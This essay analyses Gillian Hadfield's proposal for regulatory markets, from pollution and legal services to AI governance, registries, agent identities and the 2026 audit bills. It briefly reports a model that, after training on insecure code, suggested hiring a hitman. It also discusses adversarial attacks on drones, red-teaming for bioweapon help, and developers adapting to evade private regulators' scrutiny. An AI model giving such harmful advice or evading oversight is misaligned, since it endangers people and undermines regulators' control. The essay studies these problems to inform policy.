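Hadfield explains the design with a polluting factory. Suppose the government sets a limit on pollution. Under ordinary outcome-based regulation, the factory works out for itself how to comply. In a regulatory market, it must hire a licensed private regulator and follow the methods that regulator has developed. One regulator might require certain equipment, while a rival might tell factories how to run their processes and charge a different fee. The factory can choose either, much as it chooses an accounting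 firm, but both regulators must show the government that the factories they oversee stay within the same limit, or lose their licences.

Hadfield uses a comparison with carmaking to answer the objection that an extra layer between government and industry would add complexity. She says carmakers buy brakes from specialists, who make better and cheaper ones because they make little else and sell to many carmakers. A private regulator could likewise spread the cost of inventing a better method over all its customers. Her 2017 conference paper *Superregulation* presented this approach as an extension of outcome-based regulation.

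Parts of the system already exist. The Forest Stewardship Council and the International Organization for Standardization both offer standards for well-managed forests, but companies are free to ignore them. American securities brokers must answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body, and can't switch to a rival. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which Hadfield co-wrote later, warns that self-regulation, in which an industry polices itself, leaves most of the power with companies that have a conflict of interest. In her scheme, firms must buy regulation but can choose the seller, which keeps its licence only if it achieves the outcomes the government sets.

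She applies the same design to rented housing. A city might ask for reasonably safe homes, timely rent and quick, fair answers to complaints. One regulator might inspect homes and monitor tenants' finances for early signs of trouble, while another might run a cheap online system for complaints and disputes. The city would audit all the regulators.

The housing example fits her theory of law less well than the factory example does. The boycott model requires a single authoritative account of what is wrong. Two sets of anti-pollution methods cause no problem, because the public only needs to know the threshold. But a tenant has to know how to complain and what happens next, and that could change when she moves across the street. The medieval legal patchwork had the same drawback, and Hadfield credits the nation state with removing it.

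### The Legal Services Board

Hadfield's clearest precedent is the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. Parliament's 2007 reform created the Legal Services Board, an independent agency whose members the government appoints. Hadfield describes the board's only function as approving the private bodies that regulate legal services.

Hadfield concedes that these bodies did not compete much. The main ones grew out of the trade associations for barristers, solicitors and legal executives. Each required a different and costly education, so a solicitor who disliked her regulator could not easily switch to another. Hadfield expected more from the alternative business structures, which since 2015 had been able to choose between the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Bar Standards Board. In her 2020 review of legal markets, she also cited a finding by Britain's competition authority that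 regulation still followed professional titles rather than the services people sold. Practitioners whose title determines their regulator have little choice between regulators.

England therefore shows that a government can put a public body in charge of private regulators. But it is poor evidence about what happens when the regulators have to compete for customers, which is the part of the proposal that worries critics most.

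### Lenient regulators and weak governments

The law blog PrawfsBlawg held an online symposium in early 2017 on *Rules for a Flat World* and a book by Richard and Daniel Susskind about the future of the professions. In a contribution titled *Reflections on the Future of Legal Services*, Perlman (2017) agreed with Hadfield that the regulation of legal services would have to change. The legal scholar Michael Simkovic was more doubtful about markets. In *Should Venture Capitalists Compete with Law Firm Partners and Judges* (2017), he praised Hadfield's use of a British experiment in which "secret shoppers" ordered wills, and wished for more evidence of this kind. The experiment found little evidence that licensed providers made fewer mistakes, but it tested only licences for people who write wills, not competition among regulators.

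Regulators might compete by being lenient, since a factory would like one that charges and demands little. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) describes how private certifiers, such as credit rating agencies, sometimes lower their standards to win business. Hadfield answers that a lenient regulator would miss the government's targets and lose its licence, so regulators could charge less only by finding cheaper methods that work.

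This is a good answer where the government can measure the outcome quickly, as it can with smoke from a chimney. It is weaker for credit ratings, since the government may not discover a bad rating until the borrower defaults years later. Like the lawyers' clients Hadfield describes, a government that can't judge a regulator's work is buying a credence good, and it may learn that the work was poor only after a disaster. She cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max in 2018 and 2019, which happened under a system that let American aircraft makers certify their own compliance with safety standards. A regulatory market would give that job to an outsider, but the manufacturer would still choose the outsider and pay its fee.

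Simkovic also feared that large legal technology companies would use their political power to bend the law to their own interests more effectively than today's scattered lawyers can. Intuit, which sells tax software, successfully lobbied against a plan for the American government to send taxpayers forms with the figures already filled in. Small accountants and tax lawyers could hardly have organised such a campaign. He reported another concern, that officials who stop regulating industry directly will lose the knowledge they need to judge those who do.

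Hadfield anticipated part of this. In a passage that Simkovic quotes, she wrote that weak oversight "could quickly gobble up the potential benefits" of private regulation, as it can with private prisons. She also argues that a city would find it easier to watch three, five or ten regulators than thousands of landlords. That would mean less work for the city, but having so few regulators can make it harder to close one. If a city has three housing regulators and closes one, perhaps a third of its landlords need a new regulator at once, so officials may prefer to overlook a missed target. More regulators would make each licence easier to revoke, but would leave the city with more to audit.

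### People who do not choose

A factory's neighbours don't choose its regulator, and a landlord would presumably choose one for his tenants. Hadfield accepts that this makes rules on the environment, workplace safety and data security especially hard to leave to a market. She relies mainly on the government to protect outsiders through the outcomes it sets. She adds that tenants' organisations could publicise bad regulators, and that tenants with a real choice of home would press for improvements that also help tenants without one.

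The last point is optimistic, because few people in a city short of housing can turn down a flat over who regulates it. Government targets are better protection, but their effect depends heavily on how officials write them. Hadfield says each regulator would have to keep pollution below the threshold "across all of the factories it regulates". If that means an average, a regulator could offset one dirty plant with several clean ones, and people living beside the dirty plant would still be exposed to its pollution. A separate limit for each site would protect them.

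Decisions like these raise questions about democracy, which Kalis had complained was hard to reconcile with Hadfield's earlier work. Hadfield answers that voters would still control the goals. They would hold city leaders responsible for licensed regulators that cheat, just as they now do for landlords who ignore the housing code.

This works only if goals can be separated from methods, and often they can't. The housing regulator that monitors tenants' finances might do very well at getting rent paid on time, but voters may still reasonably want a say in how closely a private company can watch people's bank accounts. The city could forbid some methods, but each time it did, it would take back some of the detailed rule-writing that Hadfield wants to hand over.

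Palma Joy Strand of Creighton University raised a broader doubt in her review of *Rules for a Flat World* for the journal *Design Issues* (Strand, 2020). She called the book a wake-up call but was less confident that markets were the remedy, because law is also meant to achieve justice and equity. She would build on the many arrangements people already use to deliberate, make policy and resolve conflicts. Hadfield's comparison of law to infrastructure is compatible with this approach, since the public owns most roads. A city could keep a single public regulator for housing and have landlords and tenants help write its procedures. This would give the regulator some of the feedback Hadfield wants, although it could ignore that feedback without losing customers.

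## How did legal infrastructure become her framing for AI governance?

Hadfield first designed regulatory markets for the global economy, then spent years adapting them to artificial intelligence. From 2018 to 2023 she was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI. In December 2019 she and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, released *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, and in 2020 the paperback of *Rules for a Flat World* came out with a new prologue on AI. An expanded paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), followed a few months after ChatGPT's release. In the published version, Hadfield and Clark (2026) cite chapter 10 of the book as the source of their model. They also cite the book for the claim that governments are badly placed to take the risks needed to invent new regulatory tools.

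Clark had by then co-founded Anthropic, an AI developer that would have to buy regulation under the scheme. Hadfield is a part-time visiting researcher at Google, another developer, and works with Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for AI laws of this kind. Because the companies would choose and pay their own regulators, these ties are a reason to examine the parts of the argument about independence closely, though they don't make the argument wrong.

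The 2019 paper uses commercial drones as an example. Researchers had found that changing a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice could make an AI system call it a gibbon with near certainty. Someone might fool a drone in a similar way. A licensed private regulator might keep a secret collection of such tricks and test each drone company's software against it, while the government would set the acceptable rate of successful attacks.

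Hadfield and Clark hoped that experts would leave AI companies to start these regulators, and suggested that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could become one. Clark left OpenAI to help start a rival developer instead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is closer to what they hoped for, since its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

### The technical and democratic deficits

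Hadfield earlier argued for private regulators on the grounds that law is costly and complex and that lawmakers learn little from the people who use it. She and Clark give two other reasons, which they call a technical deficit and a democratic deficit.

The technical deficit is that governments can't tell developers in any detail what an AI system must do to count as safe or fair. They can do this for toys. In Canada, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Hadfield and Clark point out that no comparable test exists for a "fair" or "explainable" AI system.

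Governments mostly hope that private standards bodies will fill the gap. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose technical committees consist mainly of industry engineers. Hadfield and Clark bought its fourteen AI standards in 2022 for about $2,500, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents. Under ISO's later standard for managing AI systems, a company must adopt objectives such as fairness and document what it does about them, but it still decides what fairness means.

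Private bodies have long written safety standards, often without much controversy. In 1836 the Franklin Institute developed standards for steamboat boilers, and everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. But people disagree about how much bias to accept in a hiring tool, or how much risk to run for a more capable model. Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should settle such questions, and that leaving them to private bodies creates a democratic deficit.

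Hadfield and Clark's own survey of AI laws contains a partial counterexample to the technical deficit. China's standard for chatbots requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Governments can therefore write precise tests for AI, but it is harder to write tests that measure what people care about. Hadfield and Clark say the effect of the Chinese rules on the quality and cost of chatbots is still unknown.

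They doubt that hiring more engineers into government would be enough. The 2019 paper compares the US National Science Foundation, which spent about $6 billion in 2017, with Google's parent company, Alphabet, which spent $16.5 billion that year on research and development alone. If developers had to buy regulation, investors would have a reason to fund better ways of testing AI.

The two reasons also change whose work the private regulators would take over. In the book, they mostly take over detailed rule-writing from governments, while in the AI papers much of the work they would take over is now done inside the AI companies.

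### A hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that recommends job applicants for interview, and the government requires it to recommend women at a rate at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. Out of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the software recommends 200 men and 150 women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the software does not meet the requirement.

The company must hire a licensed private regulator. One regulator might inspect the data used to train the software and make the company retrain it on a more representative sample. Another might ignore the training data, test the recommendations every month and order changes when the ratio falls too low. A third might use panels of people, like juries, to judge whether the system treats different groups fairly. Hadfield and Clark describe all three approaches in an example about facial recognition. The company can pick any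 of these regulators, and officials check samples of recommendations from each regulator's customers against the threshold.

This deals with the technical deficit, because officials don't need to know how to fix the software. The democratic deficit is harder, because somebody has to choose the threshold. Suppose 200 of the men and 120 of the women would do the job well, and the software recommends exactly those people. It treats all capable applicants alike, but it recommends women at only 60 per cent of the men's rate. To reach 80 per cent without dropping any men, it would have to recommend 40 women who would not do the job well. An employer might call that unfair, but a woman might answer that the employer's idea of doing the job well comes from years of biased appraisals.

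In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) recognises that many statistical measures of bias are incompatible and says the government could choose one. It could also require that a tool not have effects that a court would find in breach of federal discrimination law. The second option keeps the choice with judges and legislators but gives the regulators a much less definite target.

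The duty to buy regulatory services matters as much as the threshold. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, but it sets no maximum level of bias and gives employers much discretion over whether the rule covers them. Wright and colleagues found in *Null Compliance* (2024) that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit.

### Working across borders

AI companies sell the same product in many countries that may want different things from it. Hadfield and Clark would let each country license the regulators it trusts. One country might accept a regulator that checks training data, while another insists on tests of the finished system. A company could then choose a regulator licensed in all its main markets, and the countries wouldn't need to agree on a common rule.

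The best precedent in the 2019 paper comes from medical device regulation. Regulators from several rich countries started trying to write uniform rules in 1992, but their group disbanded in 2011 without achieving them. A later programme instead let a manufacturer hire one approved private auditor, whose report Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States agreed to use. Public officials audit these auditors. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018.

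The programme provides good evidence that companies will use such a market and that countries can share it. It provides little evidence about safety, which Hadfield and Clark thought it was too early to judge. The auditors also check devices against standards that can be highly prescriptive, so the programme doesn't test whether governments can set only the outcome and leave the methods to private regulators.

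### A register of frontier models

Governments also need to know which AI systems exist. Hadfield argues for registration regimes that would require developers or users to record a system with a public authority before it could operate. American authorities already keep registers of cars, pesticides and medical devices, but they had none for AI models when she wrote.

Hadfield had proposed a registry in July 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher. It would cover frontier models, which they defined at first as those just beyond GPT-4, the largest model then available. A developer would tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and dangers. The government would keep this confidential. A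 developer wouldn't have to pass any test to register but could face penalties for lying or leaving things out.

Hadfield's reason is that outsiders can't find these things out for themselves. Researchers can buy a car and take it apart, but AI companies keep their training methods secret, and even the companies can't fully predict what a model will do. She cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure code. The model then suggested that someone unhappy with their spouse hire a hitman.

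Buyers would do much of the enforcement. A business would have to check that a model was registered, perhaps automatically at each use, just as an employer has to check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and law-abiding customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". It resembles the boycott in her work with Weingast, except that the government would penalise buyers who didn't join in.

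The off-switch works only where there is a buyer to check, so it doesn't cover a developer that uses a powerful model only inside its own company. Suspending a registration also can't delete copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hadfield leaves open whether the rules should cover a business that downloads such a model for its own use. She thought open-weight models were too small to count as frontier models, but by late 2026 the best were only months behind the leading closed models.

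### Identities for agents

Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents, systems that take a general instruction, make a plan and carry it out, for example by sending emails or signing contracts. She had warned about unregistered agents in *Fortune* in October 2024. She illustrates the problem with a test suggested by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by selling things online. The agent might hire people, order stock and set prices. If it breaks a contract, the supplier needs to know whom to sue.

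A company already has to register in each state where it does business and name someone there who can receive legal papers, so a supplier can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. An AI agent's registration could name the person or business responsible for it. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let agents own property and be sued themselves, in which case they would also need assets or insurance to pay what they owed. Either way, the state could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules, and businesses that checked the register would stop dealing with it.

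Some of what she wrote about the technology in mid-2025 is out of date. She said the agents then available needed constant supervision, and it was uncertain whether more independent ones would become feasible. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models could complete about half of a set of mainly software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. This makes her question about whom to sue more urgent, though completing such tasks isn't the same as running a business.

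Registration is less closely connected to the book than regulatory markets are. In *Rules for a Flat World*, Hadfield described people who can't borrow against their homes because they can't prove they own them, and in 2026 she again used property registers to show what registration makes possible. But registering models and agents gives the state a new job, while the book is mainly about the state handing some of its work to others.

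### When the outcome is hard to measure

A hiring tool makes thousands of recommendations, so officials can soon see whether its regulator is doing its job. Catastrophes are too rare to provide the same evidence. Suppose each customer of a careless regulator has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each customer of a careful regulator has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If each regulator oversees five developers for ten years, the chance of a clean record is about 95 per cent for the careful one (0.999⁵⁰) and 61 per cent for the careless one (0.99⁵⁰), so officials who waited for results would probably renew both licences.

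To address the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark therefore propose that the government instead license companies that do "red-teaming", which means attacking a model to find out what it can be made to do. A group of experts would decide whether a company's methods warranted "high confidence" that the model wouldn't help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. They would also define "high confidence", and might develop specific measures later.

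The experts would be judging methods, although Hadfield and Clark describe this as oversight focused on outcomes. That may be the best anyone can do, but the government would need people who understand red-teaming well enough to tell good work from bad, which leaves much of the technical deficit in place. Hadfield replies that officials can judge performance without knowing how to achieve it. This is true of the hiring tool, but she also says that there is no established science for evaluating the risks of AI systems, and without one it is hard to see how officials would judge performance on weapons. She and Clark concede that the scheme would ease the problem of recruiting technical experts into government but not eliminate it.

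Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Officials could ask regulators to run similar trials. But this one tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026, and developers had newer models by then. Officials could also hide a dangerous ability in a model, give the model to each regulator, and see which ones find it. That would catch lazy regulators, though only for dangers that officials had already thought of.

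Competition could make matters worse, because officials who can't measure the outcome will struggle to spot a lenient regulator that cuts its costs by testing less. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of private regulators and AI companies to show that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can fail, because companies adapt to how hard the regulators are looking. In the model, a better approach is to pay regulators by default and withhold the money when they miss something they should have caught. This helps only if somebody eventually discovers what they missed.

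Regulators may also have too few customers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. A proposed federal law on frontier models would require audits of four companies. A regulator that loses one of them might lose a quarter of its business or more, so it has a strong reason to keep that customer happy.

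To keep private regulators honest, Hadfield relies on the threat of losing a licence and on rival regulators, who would have reason to report a cheat. She thinks private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones and may be harder. Much depends on the government's willingness to use its powers, and she and Clark say their model can't supply political will. The case for licensing red-teamers to test frontier models is therefore mostly that they would be more independent than the developers' own staff. That is a real advantage, but a public agency could do the same testing without needing to please the companies it tested.

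### Bills and laws in 2026

California has gone furthest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers. OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own rules before national and international standards were ready.

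Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reported that Fathom, the non-profit Hadfield works with, sponsored SB 813. News reports differ on how much the new laws require. Telecompaper called the SB 813 framework voluntary, but the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits and assessments are mandatory. The provisions Xinhua describes govern who may verify and audit AI, but don't themselves require developers to hire anyone. If verification is voluntary, California has adopted the licensed private bodies from Hadfield's scheme but not the requirement that developers buy their services.

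It will also be difficult for verifiers to stay independent of developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for their models, and OpenAI paid for the credits. A verifier that needs a developer's help to fund its work will find it harder to criticise that developer.

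In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Hadfield says the draft incorporates elements of regulatory markets. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

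In July the audits reappeared in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Baeza Garcia (2026) described it as drawn from the larger draft. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called it a meaningful step but criticized its lack of truly independent verification. Congress had not passed it by 4 December, when Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan's revised version would let the government block dangerous models but set no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, auditors would have no fixed outcome to hold developers to, and the government would have none to use in licensing auditors.
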